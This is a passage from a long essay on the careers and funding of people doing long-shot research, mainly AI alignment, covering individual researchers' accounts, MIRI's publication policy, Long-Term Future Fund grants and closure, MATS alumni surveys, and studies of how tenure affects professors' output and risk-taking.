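Two weeks after the announcement he added a note saying that his biggest strategic mistake was probably chasing results and jobs from the beginning. He thought that if he had spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning, he would have produced results much faster once he had funding. In December he added that projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, so that each built on the last. He also wondered whether he should have chosen the theory of programming languages, which already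 interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant. He may have been right both times, but this change of view within nine months shows how hard it is to find the cause of a failed career, even one's own.

Very little of this comes from choosing long-shot research. His projects mostly took months and ended in working code, so they were closer to incremental research, and he doesn't mention an idea that turned out to be false. Someone with the same gaps in training would also have struggled to get paid for ordinary machine-learning research from Kagoshima. He needed to work remotely for family reasons and knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him on those terms. His career plan was a long shot because it depended on a handful of employers and funders who had never worked with him.

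The choice of field did hurt Möhn by making it hard to judge his own work. He writes that he can tell whether software works, but that research always left him "full of doubt" about whether he was doing anything useful. A mentor could have settled some of that doubt, and he later told a reader that he would have liked one in early 2016, with the patience and time for a weekly call.

He considered spending three months improving his machine-learning skills and then applying for engineering jobs that might lead back to alignment. But the pandemic had begun and he disliked risking his income, so he took a software job as soon as he could. Software had a far larger job market than the work he was leaving, and his four years of attempts had produced public code that a software employer could read. He also stayed involved in the field, spending four months from October 2020 coordinating applications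 to AI Safety Camp.

### Wentworth's guide

Wentworth quit his job in late 2018, tried several things over the next year, and got his first grant in late 2019. By the time he wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year and had received several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. Each application took him about a day, and a decision usually came within a month.

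Wentworth thinks alignment suits independent researchers because nobody has yet found the right way to frame its problems. In an established science, a newcomer can learn the accepted methods from a supervisor and apply them to the next open question. Wentworth compares alignment to the study of light before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. If the existing approaches are probably inadequate, people who aren't committed to them have an advantage. But nobody shares the newcomer's assumptions, so independent researchers have to spend a lot of time explaining why they chose a problem and why their tools might solve it.

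The guide describes three ways to convince the fund, which Wentworth took from a conversation with one of its managers:

1. An application that itself shows a real understanding of the alignment problem and a serious research strategy, which is rare.
2. A reference from someone the fund managers know and trust.
3. Public writing that shows the same understanding, such as posts on LessWrong.

He expects most newcomers to need the third. He advises them to write down what they think the most important problems are, how they plan to solve them and how they reached these views, with plenty of examples. He guesses that a large majority of people who can explain this clearly get paid. He calls the advice speculative, and the fund did not endorse it.

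The evidence he offers funders is therefore mostly his reasoning. This is useful for a long shot, because a funder can learn something about a researcher from a good account of why an idea might work, even if the idea fails. But it only works if the reader knows enough to tell good reasoning from confident writing. Posting isn't enough either, since Möhn had written analyses and published his 23 project definitions.

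Wentworth also had more to start from than his informal tone suggests. He never went to graduate school, but he says his undergraduate courses closely resembled a doctoral programme. He draws on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics, and advises others to use whatever knowledge the rest of the field lacks. He had been writing on LessWrong and researching related problems before he quit, and he could afford to go about a year before his first grant. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* (2022) makes the same point from a newcomer's side. It lists as a problem that people must study unpaid, usually alongside a job or a degree, before they are good enough to win a grant, and says some take strange financial risks to get the time.

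In a later post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth is much gloomier about who gets funded. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months on a hard problem and correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere. She either changes subject or carries on until her funders notice that she has produced nothing. Bob picks an easier problem, gets some results and keeps his funding, whether or not the results matter. Repeated over many people, this leaves a field full of researchers like Bob.

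That is hard to reconcile with the guide, in which a clear plan is nearly enough to get paid. Perhaps a plan can win the first grant, while the second depends on what the first one produced. Möhn's experience fits this, since Christiano paid for nine months and then stopped. Wentworth himself says that some people do make headway on the hard problems, and that they tend to have roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist. He thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. If so, his earlier guide suits far fewer people than would like to follow it.

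### Research that MIRI decided not to publish

In 2017 MIRI started looking for new foundations for AI, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal values during training. Its researchers expected systems trained in that way to be too opaque to align. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, announced that most of the institute's results would from then on stay internal unless someone decided to release them. (Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director.)

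Soares argued that a deep insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody can easily tell in advance which insights will. MIRI's researchers had noticed they were avoiding whole areas of thought for this reason, and they thought more freely once they knew their ideas would stay private. He also wanted to save the time spent explaining half-formed ideas, which he doubted would help outsiders much.

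He said openly that he expected MIRI to find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get advice from people elsewhere and raise money. Fundraising remained harder for a long time. In the online discussion of a fundraiser by MIRI (2025), a reader asked for a list of past projects with their costs and hours, even if some were too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that people exaggerate how much the institute withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that it does publish some lists of its work.

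Soares did not list the effect on his staff's later careers, although the same post invited software engineers to join. An engineer who joined would write code that no future employer could see. The code would be in Haskell, which relatively few companies use, and Soares expected most outsiders to see no practical interest in the project.

The policy may have hurt the staff less than it seems, because their work was hard to publish anyway. Soares complained that AI has no venue for papers whose only result is that their authors are less confused about something, and that such results tend to sound obvious once stated. Without the policy, the staff might have had few papers and some puzzling forum posts, but they would also have had a public codebase to show employers.

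### After the programme failed

Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the project. If the person in charge could not tell bad execution from a bad idea, an employer who had seen none of the work could not either, so the employer could not observe effort, as in Gross and Bergstrom's model.

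MIRI had paid salaries throughout, on a total budget of a little over $7.4 million in 2020, so the staff did not have to finance the attempt. Some then left because the institute was moving away from the work that suited them best. Others tried to rescue the research or moved to different experiments. MIRI did not name them, and no engineer from the programme seems to have published an account of looking for the next job. They could list MIRI on a CV and ask Soares for a reference. That would help at another alignment nonprofit but very little at an ordinary software company, though the company would at least test their programming.

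Most of the people who have said where they went had public work. When Evan Hubinger joined MIRI, he and MIRI agreed that his research would remain public by default. By the end of 2020 he had published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and several shorter pieces. After three years he left for Anthropic, where he had already collaborated on a paper. He explains in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that he wanted to be closer to the most capable models. He left by choice and kept an affiliation with MIRI.

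Buck Shlegeris, who spoke publicly about alignment while at MIRI, joined the nonprofit Redwood Research in mid-2021 and became its chief executive, according to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. The profile doesn't name the projects he worked on at MIRI, so it's unclear whether the closed programme helped or hurt his career.

Abram Demski lost his job for a different reason. In 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research and closed his team. He had worked on agent foundations, mostly in public, and was best known for *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to the problems facing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. When MIRI (2024) reported in its newsletter that it had parted ways with the team, one reader asked how the researchers would support themselves.

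When Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he had been out of work for a little over a month. Discussing his team's future, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He set up a page where readers could pay him monthly. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of subscribers at the highest tier to make a salary, while others signed up and urged him to add more expensive tiers.

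By January 2026, when Demski wrote *Understanding Trust project update*, grants and donations had covered his research for 2025 and 2026. He had published two papers, supervised four people on a project, and was raising money for 2027. MATS's 2026 mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, also lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE. Even with a strong reputation among the few people who understand his subject, he had a difficult few months and still has to raise funding about a year at a time.

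Demski writes that his time at MIRI left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He thinks secrecy slows research considerably because outsiders can't respond to the work, though he accepts that some of it should stay private.

### Working without supervision

Thomas Kwa was on a later MIRI team, formed in 2022, that rarely saw its mentor. He describes the experience in an online conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). The team wanted fundamental insights into how an idealised goal-directed reasoner would think. For most of the year, they would take up a problem, decide after days or months that it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it. Kwa was underwhelmed by what they produced, though he says he learned to think more concretely.

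The members met Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. That averages more than three hours a week, as much as many doctoral students get. But for five weeks at a time, nobody with experience told them whether they were going wrong. Kwa would have preferred a short weekly meeting, which Soares said would be more taxing for him. One member had a master's degree in physics, and none of the others had more than a year and a half of research experience.

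Confidentiality made this worse. Members could share their own ideas outside the group but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because they were there to absorb his way of thinking, they could rarely tell which ideas were his, so they shared very little. Shlegeris eventually talked to them and pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier had he heard them sooner. Kwa then looked for projects with faster feedback and for collaborators who had a doctorate or had published two papers at leading conferences, credentials his own team had lacked.

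Kwa's experience weakens the argument for beginners working unsupervised. Wentworth may be right that a field without settled methods needs people who work independently of existing agendas, and Soares has pointed out that solitary or isolated people did much early-stage science. But someone with little research experience cannot easily tell a hard problem from a hopeless one, and Kwa found that he learned very little from the directions his team abandoned. Independent work that fails also earns no qualification, whereas a doctoral student whose research turns out dull usually still gets the degree.

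The two sides are partly talking about different people, since Wentworth wrote for readers who already have graduate-level skills. What they disagree about is how much an experienced critic would improve an independent researcher's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher on a hopeless project has a 5% chance each month of realising it. They will take 20 months on average. If a critic also has a 20% chance each month of convincing them, the monthly chance rises to 24% and the average falls to about four months:

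$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.24, \qquad 1 \div 0.24 \approx 4.2$$

Now suppose the critic is just as sceptical of strange ideas that are sound, and has a 5% chance each month of talking a researcher out of one. Only about 16% of the sound projects would survive three years ($0.95^{36}$). A supervisor who can end the project is therefore dangerous for a long shot, while a critic whom the researcher can overrule is mostly a benefit. Independent researchers can have such a critic and remain independent, if they know someone good enough who is willing to spend the time.

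### Why some stayed

Success doesn't explain who stayed. Nobody has solved the problems Wentworth and Demski work on, and MIRI's leaders kept their posts after their main programme failed.

Public work probably mattered more. Wentworth, Demski and Hubinger had all published enough for a stranger in the field to judge how they think and, partly as a result, had people who would vouch for them. Living far from the field's centres seems to matter less once a researcher is known. MATS lists Demski's location as Grand Rapids, Michigan, while Möhn was equally remote but had no reputation to make up for it.

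Some of them had enough money to go without a grant for a while. Wentworth could wait about a year for one, and Demski says his money will last beyond the two years his grants covered. Möhn worked part-time for 20 months before anyone funded him, and left within about two months of the funding running out. A general shortage of grants is less likely to explain his leaving, as Wentworth got his first grant only a few months before the funds turned Möhn down.

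But three histories can't establish any of this. If ten yes-or-no traits were assigned at random to two people, they would differ on about five, and each difference would look like a reason why one succeeded. Möhn and Wentworth differed in training, savings, location, subject and the amount they had written, and we can't tell from their stories which of these mattered. Möhn also wrote as he gave up and Wentworth while things were going well, so each explains his result by what he did, and both probably understate luck. The MIRI engineers who might have had the worst time have written nothing. A fairer comparison would start with everyone who received a first grant in the same year and find out where they are now.

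## Grants to individuals: the Long-Term Future Fund from 2018 to its closure

The Long-Term Future Fund turned down Möhn's application and paid Wentworth several times. For years it was the obvious place for someone like Ruth to apply, because it paid people who had no employer. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Donors supplied the money, and a few managers, most of whom had other jobs in the field, chose the grants. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was about $42,000.

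### What a grant paid

EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) describes a round in which 21 recipients received a total of $875,150. Four were individuals working on technical alignment problems, who got $30,000 each. One of the four was a doctoral student who wanted to drop his teaching work for a term or more. Another recipient got $10,000 to study machine learning before starting a PhD. The round also funded a biosecurity summit, a forecasting website and a postdoctoral post in psychology.

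Later grants were often larger. Six-month grants for alignment study or research in 2022 included one of about $4,500 and one of $70,000, and Wentworth received $180,000 for a year. The managers often aimed to pay about 70% of what they thought the person could earn in industry. They wanted the grants to let good people afford the move without attracting anyone who was after easy money.

Jay Bailey, a software engineer with no background in machine learning, published an account of his six-month grant to study alignment. The official guidance was to spend an hour or two on the application, but he agonised for days over how much to ask for because he had no other grants for comparison. He eventually gave the fund three figures, equal to 50%, 75% and 100% of his pay as a contractor. The fund chose 75% and added money for tutoring and computing. He had planned about 25 hours of concentrated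 work a week and managed about 20. After five months he won a place on the MATS programme.

A grant is worth less than a salary of the same size. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By his estimate, a researcher who could earn $100,000 in industry and takes a $70,000 grant instead gets the equivalent of a salary between $50,000 and about $58,000. The fund provided no office, and grantees who wanted a pension had to pay into one out of the grant. A grant also has no notice period, because its end date is set from the start.

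A grantee also has no manager. Bailey made up for this by asking a support organisation and people at AI labs to criticise his study plan, and he learned that he could skip much of the mathematics he had planned to study first.

Some grants were meant for people between jobs. In 2019 Habryka recommended $30,000 for a researcher who had recently left an organisation and was looking for a new place to work. He argued that low pay in the field left people with few savings when a job didn't work out, so they had to chase short-term income when they should have been learning from what had gone wrong. Ruth would have had a good case for such a grant after her project failed.

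### What applicants had to show

The fund's managers relied heavily on their own impressions of applicants and on people they trusted. In 2019 one manager recommended grants of $30,000 each to three independent researchers because he found their research directions promising and learned a lot whenever he talked to them. He had founded a company with one of them. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the three researchers' work.

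Habryka recommended the doctoral student's grant even though he thought the student's topic, limiting the side effects of an AI system's actions, was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment. He was impressed that the student had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, written up his ideas clearly and asked for criticism early. Habryka also checked with researchers who were excited about the topic, and said he would probably not have recommended the grant without their support.

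A fund manager who has read someone's notes for a year knows something about their effort, which eases the problem in Gross and Bergstrom's model. But this helps little with applicants the manager doesn't know.

The managers sometimes funded research they could not follow. In 2023 the fund agreed to pay half of Vanessa Kosoy's salary for two years, $100,000 in all, for her mathematical research on learning and alignment. Habryka had engaged with the research relatively little and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on references and her contributions to other discussions.

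### Getting the next grant

EA Funds told applicants that it typically made one-off decisions and that its managers changed from time to time. It would consider longer commitments, and it offered to tell people how difficult it expected getting future funding to be. A researcher who wanted to continue usually had to apply again. The doctoral student did so and received further grants of about $30,000 in 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a year's work.

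Repeated applications are a particular problem for long shots. Suppose a project takes four years and each renewal application has an 80% chance of success. With six-month grants, the researcher has to succeed seven times after the first grant, which has about a 21% chance of happening ($0.8^7$). With one-year grants the chance is 51%, and with two-year grants it is 80%. The real odds are probably worse, because a long shot may have no results to show when the researcher reapplies. Bailey planned to apply for another grant only if he could not find a job, and he thought he could produce interesting findings within three months of starting independent research, which a theorist can rarely expect to do.

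Waiting for a decision adds to applicants' uncertainty. In June 2021 EA Funds replaced its fixed application rounds with rolling applications, and aimed to decide most of them within 21 days and all of them within 42. The median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, which is fast for a funder. Someone whose grant ended in March could apply in January and still have time to look for work if rejected.

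### How 23 early grants turned out

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) rated 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
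| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants went at least as well as expected, and the outcomes of six were unclear. The success rate was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on how those six turned out. The unclear grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, so they account for more than a third of the money.

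Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and then made a judgement. He worked mostly alone and asked few people about their projects because that would have taken much more effort. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a possible conflict of interest. His ratings measure success against expectations, which may have been low for a speculative project, so a grant could go "as expected" without producing much.

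Many of the grants were not for research, including the two for which Sempere published ratings. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000, which Sempere rated as more successful than expected. The other grant gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow, which survived and moved its events online. Both outcomes are easy to check, but they are weak evidence of how often alignment research succeeds.

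The rounds are also old. The managers had only recently taken over when they made these grants, and commenters told Sempere that the fund had changed a lot by 2021.

When Sempere could find nothing about a project online, he was at first inclined to assume it had failed. When he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that the grantees had produced work, but it was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. Employers who look up an independent researcher can easily make the same mistake, and they are much less likely to follow up. A grantee can reduce this risk with little effort by putting a short report online under their own name, listing what they tried and why it didn't work. Bailey did this for his study grant, and he wrote the post fairly quickly.

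Sempere thought grantees who had already done similar work performed significantly better. This suggests people should work on something unpaid until they can show they are good at it, and then apply, roughly as Wentworth did. Sempere notes this approach has trade-offs.

He did not publish his ratings of the other grantees because he thought most of them had taken risky bets with a high expected value, and that a negative public review could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. That is fair to the researchers, but nobody else can check his ratings or find out which kinds of project failed.

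### When the funder itself fails

Some researchers have lost their funding through no fault of their own. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had funded the FTX Future Fund, which began making grants earlier that year, including some for AI safety work. The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

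Anyone who had left a job because of such a promise now had neither the job nor the money. People the fund had already paid worried that they might have to return money they had spent on rent, because bankruptcy law allows creditors' representatives to recover some payments made before a collapse.

The collapse also made it harder to get money elsewhere. People who had lost grants turned to the remaining funders, whose own donors had become more cautious or poorer. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022 it raised its standards because less money was available for this kind of work. Under those standards, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

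By July 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month and had less than $1 million in reserve. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of applications that met its standards. One person who had applied in April emailed twice over the next four months and got no reply. A manager later apologised for the delay.

Relying on several funders gives a researcher less protection when those funders depend on the same donors. Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. If two funders each have a 10% chance of running short of money in a given year, and the risks are independent, both will run short in only 1% of years. If they depend on the same few donors, that could rise to nearly 10%. Personal savings are safer because they don't depend on any donor.

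Nonprofit employees are also at risk when their employer loses a funder, but the nonprofit may have reserves and a fundraiser. An independent researcher has to look for money while doing the research.

### Where MATS alumni went

Sempere's review covers a few grants from one fund. Surveys of MATS alumni give broader evidence of how many early-career alignment researchers become independent, though they also have problems.

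In 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 22% were doing something else or had no work. Some of the independent researchers may also have been unpaid, because the question covered what people did, not who paid them.

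One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me now". Another called independent research gruelling and lonely. But 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post.

MATS also followed up with participants in a four-month extension that ended in July 2024. Trainees who wanted to continue their projects could join if they had found their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. About five months after it ended, 18 of the 36 participants replied. Six of them (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were pursuing a PhD and three (17%) had no work.

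The three without work are too few to give a reliable rate. The share of participants without work could range from 8%, if all 18 people who did not reply had found work, to 58%, if none had, though neither extreme is likely. Still, it is worrying that anyone in this group was out of work, since each had a mentor's endorsement and had recently won a grant. MATS itself counted these cases as a partial failure of the help it gives people when they leave.

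For some of the six, independent research was probably a second choice. Almost all of the 16 participants who answered a survey near the end of the extension hoped to join an existing safety organisation. About three-quarters of extension participants had finished and published their work in some form, so a lack of output doesn't explain why so few got these jobs. MATS pointed out that there are more interested researchers than positions. Most of those considering independent research were worried about its stability.

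The latest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies from participants in programmes going back to the first. MATS gives neither a response rate nor a figure for independent research or unemployment, and warns that mostly engaged and successful participants chose to reply. It reports that 50% to more than 80% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, but the detailed table is hard to believe. For one group of 18 people, it lists 94% as working at a safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. Either the categories overlap heavily or someone coded the answers wrongly. We cannot tell from the survey whether independent research became more or less common after 2024.

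In both earlier surveys, about three in ten respondents were working independently. Neither survey could show how long people stay independent, which matters more for a long shot. A single survey can't distinguish a researcher who spends six months between jobs on a grant from one who spends four years on an obscure problem. MATS could tell them apart by asking the same people every year.

### Why the fund closed

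EA Funds announced the closure on 11 August 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund still had about $3.7 million. The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives the same date for the launch of the successor fund. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, gives his reasons for the closure and says that other managers may not agree with all of them.

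Parikh and his colleagues wanted to do other things. He thought people learn more about what needs funding by running organisations or doing research than by reading applications full time. Habryka had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together. Other funders had also entered the field since 2017, when few paid for AI safety work, and now ran large programmes for technical research and career changes.

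Parikh writes that many of the grants he was most excited about, such as grants to individuals, were legally complicated or risky for the Centre for Effective Altruism's reputation. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself limiting what he would consider. Universities and charities already have accountants and lawyers, but a funder supporting a person living abroad on savings must do much of the legal and accounting work itself, for a much smaller grant.

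Parikh decided against handing the fund to a new team under the old name because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. He is probably right, given how much the managers relied on personal impressions and trusted contacts. That reliance also means researchers who spent years earning these managers' trust will have to start again with new ones, unless the old managers keep making grants elsewhere, as some plan to.

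About three-quarters of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the rest will go to the fund's successor. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the managers intend to hand out the last of the old fund's balance in late 2026.

### What individuals can apply for now

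The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also accepts applications from individuals at any time. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, it typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. It funds technical research, policy work and training for researchers. Lowe Lundin heads it full-time, and Parikh advises him. Most managers of the old fund worked on it part-time.

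The new fund describes itself as tolerant of failure. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to make up for the rest, the same reasoning as in section one's portfolio of 100 long shots. The fund also recognises that applicants may take a safer option, such as a PhD, if the money doesn't come in time. It has not yet promised any response times, and it warned that decisions would be slow at first. It plans to publish figures in its first quarterly report, due before the end of 2026.

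The new fund started with roughly $1 million from the old fund, about as much as the old fund spent in a month in early 2023. That would pay for a little over 20 grants of the old fund's average size, and the new fund is looking for more donors. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* does not yet recommend it, because the team is new and has no record to assess. An evaluation will most likely follow in early 2027.

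Individuals can also apply to Lightcone Commons, which plans to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and hold a new round about every three months. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow. An applicant with an unusual idea may therefore need to convince only one evaluator whom a donor trusts. Larger funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also pay for ambitious work.

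The new fund mainly supports people and organisations starting something new, and much of its case to donors is that the field needs more organisations. This could be awkward for long-shot research. A researcher with a fresh idea fits well, but one in the third year of searching for the same definition, with no results yet, is no longer starting anything and may not look much like a founder. Ruth could probably have got her first grant from the new fund, but it is less clear who would have funded her third year.

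## What 12,611 US professors did after they got tenure

With tenure, Ruth could have searched for her definition for a decade without asking a fund for a third year's salary, and her university could not have dismissed her merely for failing to find it. Defenders of tenure often say this security encourages bolder research.

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 12,611 US professors, starting from three views of what tenure does. Tenure may select people who would work hard under any contract, it may make people work hard until they get it and then let them coast, or it may free them to try things that will probably fail.

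The study started from yearly staff lists covering about 314,000 professors at universities that award PhDs. It dated tenure to the year someone went from assistant to associate professor. It kept people who made this step between 2012 and 2015, so that each person's papers could be followed for five years on either side. It left out the humanities, where books often count for more than articles, and particle physics, where publication and co-author counts are very different from those in other fields. The remaining 15 disciplines include computer science.

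### More papers before tenure, fewer hits after it

The average professor's output rose steeply and peaked the year before tenure. This happened whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after their PhD, and at universities of every rank. Colleagues' publication rates also became more alike as the decision approached and then spread out again.

Output fell after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. In the other ten disciplines, including computer science, it stayed near its peak. Very few people in any discipline stopped publishing. Tripodi suggested to Physics World, in *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, that teams and steady funding help laboratory fields keep up their output. Theoretical alignment research looks more like mathematics than laboratory biology because people mostly do it alone or in small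 groups, so a tenured theorist's output would probably fall.

Tripodi and colleagues found that the share of hit papers (the most cited 5%, as in the NIH study) fell after tenure across the disciplines, and the number of hits per professor generally fell too. Over the eleven years studied, professors were also more likely to have written their most cited paper before tenure than after it. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers shuffled the citation scores among each person's papers 100 times and compared the results with the real timing. In samples of scientists chosen without regard to tenure, the most cited paper came at a random point in each scientist's sequence of papers.

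Some of this drop would appear even if tenure changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose 100 identical professors each have a 50% chance of writing a hit in any five-year period, and the university gives tenure only to those who have written one. About 50 get tenure, but only about 25 of them will write a hit in the next five years. The success rate halves without any change in effort or risk-taking. Real committees consider much more than hits, so the true effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

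Citation counts may also understate the value of the later papers, some of which appeared as recently as 2020. Unusual work is slow to gain recognition, so a professor who turned to it after tenure could look less successful just because of that delay.

### New topics, and slightly more novelty

Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty in two ways, because work can be new to a professor without being new to science.

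To identify topics that were new to a professor, they linked any two of that professor's papers that cited the same source, then used a program to sort the linked papers into clusters. They treated each cluster as a topic and counted it as new if all its papers came after tenure. This method needs a fair number of papers, so they applied it to the 8,963 professors with at least five before tenure and five after.

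About two-thirds of these professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Nearly all kept at least one topic from before. New topics contributed a good deal to output. When Tripodi and colleagues counted only papers on topics begun before tenure, output fell afterwards in every discipline, including the laboratory ones.

The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because scientists pick up new topics throughout their careers and some of these professors might have done so without tenure. A new cluster can also be a modest step, such as applying a familiar method to a neighbouring problem.

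To find out whether a paper was new to science, they looked at the journals it cited. For each pair of journals in the reference list, they calculated whether scientists cite the two together more or less often than chance would predict. A machine-learning journal would make an ordinary pair with a statistics journal and a strange one with a journal of medieval law. They then ranked the pairs from strangest to most ordinary, and counted the paper as novel if scientists cite even the pair a tenth of the way down together less often than chance predicts. Because the test uses that pair instead of the strangest one, a single unusual reference isn't enough to make a paper novel.

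The share of novel papers rose slightly after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues compared each professor's papers before and after tenure, allowing for subfield, and estimate that the chance of a paper being novel rose by about 1.6 percentage points. The rise was about 0.7 points when they compared papers within the same journal. The professors in this analysis had about 32 papers each over the eleven years, or roughly three a year. At that rate, a rise of 1.6 points comes to one extra novel paper in five years for every four professors.

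These estimates also don't adjust for the calendar year, so part of the rise could come from science as a whole citing more widely. But Tripodi and colleagues found an increase even when they ranked each paper's novelty only against papers from the same subfield and year, so that trend is unlikely to explain all of the rise.

The trend in publication rates changed sharply at the tenure decision, while novelty rose gradually across the whole period. A real effect of tenure could still look gradual, because professors who feel free on the day of the decision need time to start an unusual project and publish it, and that time varies. The effect of getting older and better known could look gradual too.

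About 5,000 professors published on a new topic after tenure, so papers by the same person could be compared. Their most successful papers were those they wrote before tenure on topics they later kept. After tenure, their papers on new topics were more novel than their papers on old ones, and more often hits. This might encourage a professor who is considering leaving a familiar subject, but it covers only new topics that produced papers. A professor who spent those five years on Ruth's problem and got nowhere would appear in the data only as someone who published a little less.

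### Four groups without tenure

Tripodi and colleagues compared the professors with four other groups to see whether the turning point came from tenure or from age:

- people with a PhD from the same field and year who did not have tenure by the end of the period (about 1,500 in each group)
- people with American PhDs who moved to Britain, Germany or France, where the tenure track is less common
- people with American PhDs who went to work for US government bodies, such as the national laboratories
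- staff at two large research universities whose posts could not lead to tenure

Publication rates in these groups changed smoothly, with no sharp turn like the one at tenure. Together with the result for professors who got tenure early or late, this is good evidence that the rush to publish comes from the tenure deadline.

The evidence on risk is weaker, because these comparisons cover how much people published, not how novel their papers were. Scientists in government laboratories may also become bolder in their forties. Tripodi and colleagues say that their results on novelty are correlations and do not show that tenure causes bolder work.

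All the professors in the main sample also got tenure. Anyone who gambled as an assistant professor and lost would have been in the comparison group or out of academia. Tripodi and colleagues leave people who were denied tenure to future research. The careers of those people matter most to a junior academic weighing a long shot, and a study of people who got tenure cannot describe them.

"After tenure, people take more risk," Dashun Wang, one of the study's senior researchers, told Musser. He is right about the direction, but one extra novel paper for every four professors is a small increase for people who have gained lifetime job security. Musser also reports that professors in solitary fields such as mathematics and economics publish less after tenure because they have branched out. A closer look at economists gives little support to that claim.

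### Economists after tenure

In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) followed 980 professors from leading US economics and finance departments for five years before tenure and ten years after. They called a paper a home run if it was among the 10% most cited of its year, and a bomb if it was among the 10% least cited.

Total output and home runs both fell by about 30% in the two years after tenure. Brogaard and colleagues attribute much of this to timing, since people tend to get tenure just after their best period of work. They focused more on the following eight years, when output fell by a further 15%, home runs fell by 35% and bombs rose by 35%. A paper's chance of being a home run fell from 20% in the tenure year to 15% ten years later.

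Brogaard and colleagues concluded that economists take fewer risks after tenure. If tenured economists had taken more risks, they should have written more highly cited papers as well as more rarely cited ones.

They considered several other explanations. Tenured professors do more committee work, but busy professors would presumably drop their least promising projects first, assuming they can tell which those are, and the number of the weakest papers rose. Bold work may take longer to gain recognition, but the pattern was the same among papers that had had at least ten years to collect citations. It also held among people who had started out at one of ten highly prestigious universities.

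Brogaard and colleagues also compared each economist's papers before and after tenure and found no greater tendency to work with new co-authors, publish in new journals or move into new subject areas. In Tripodi and colleagues' data, two-thirds of professors took up new topics, but the two studies measure different things. An economist can take up a new topic and still publish in the same journals. Brogaard and colleagues also counted only papers in 51 economics and finance journals, so an economist who left to work on biology would look like one who had stopped publishing.

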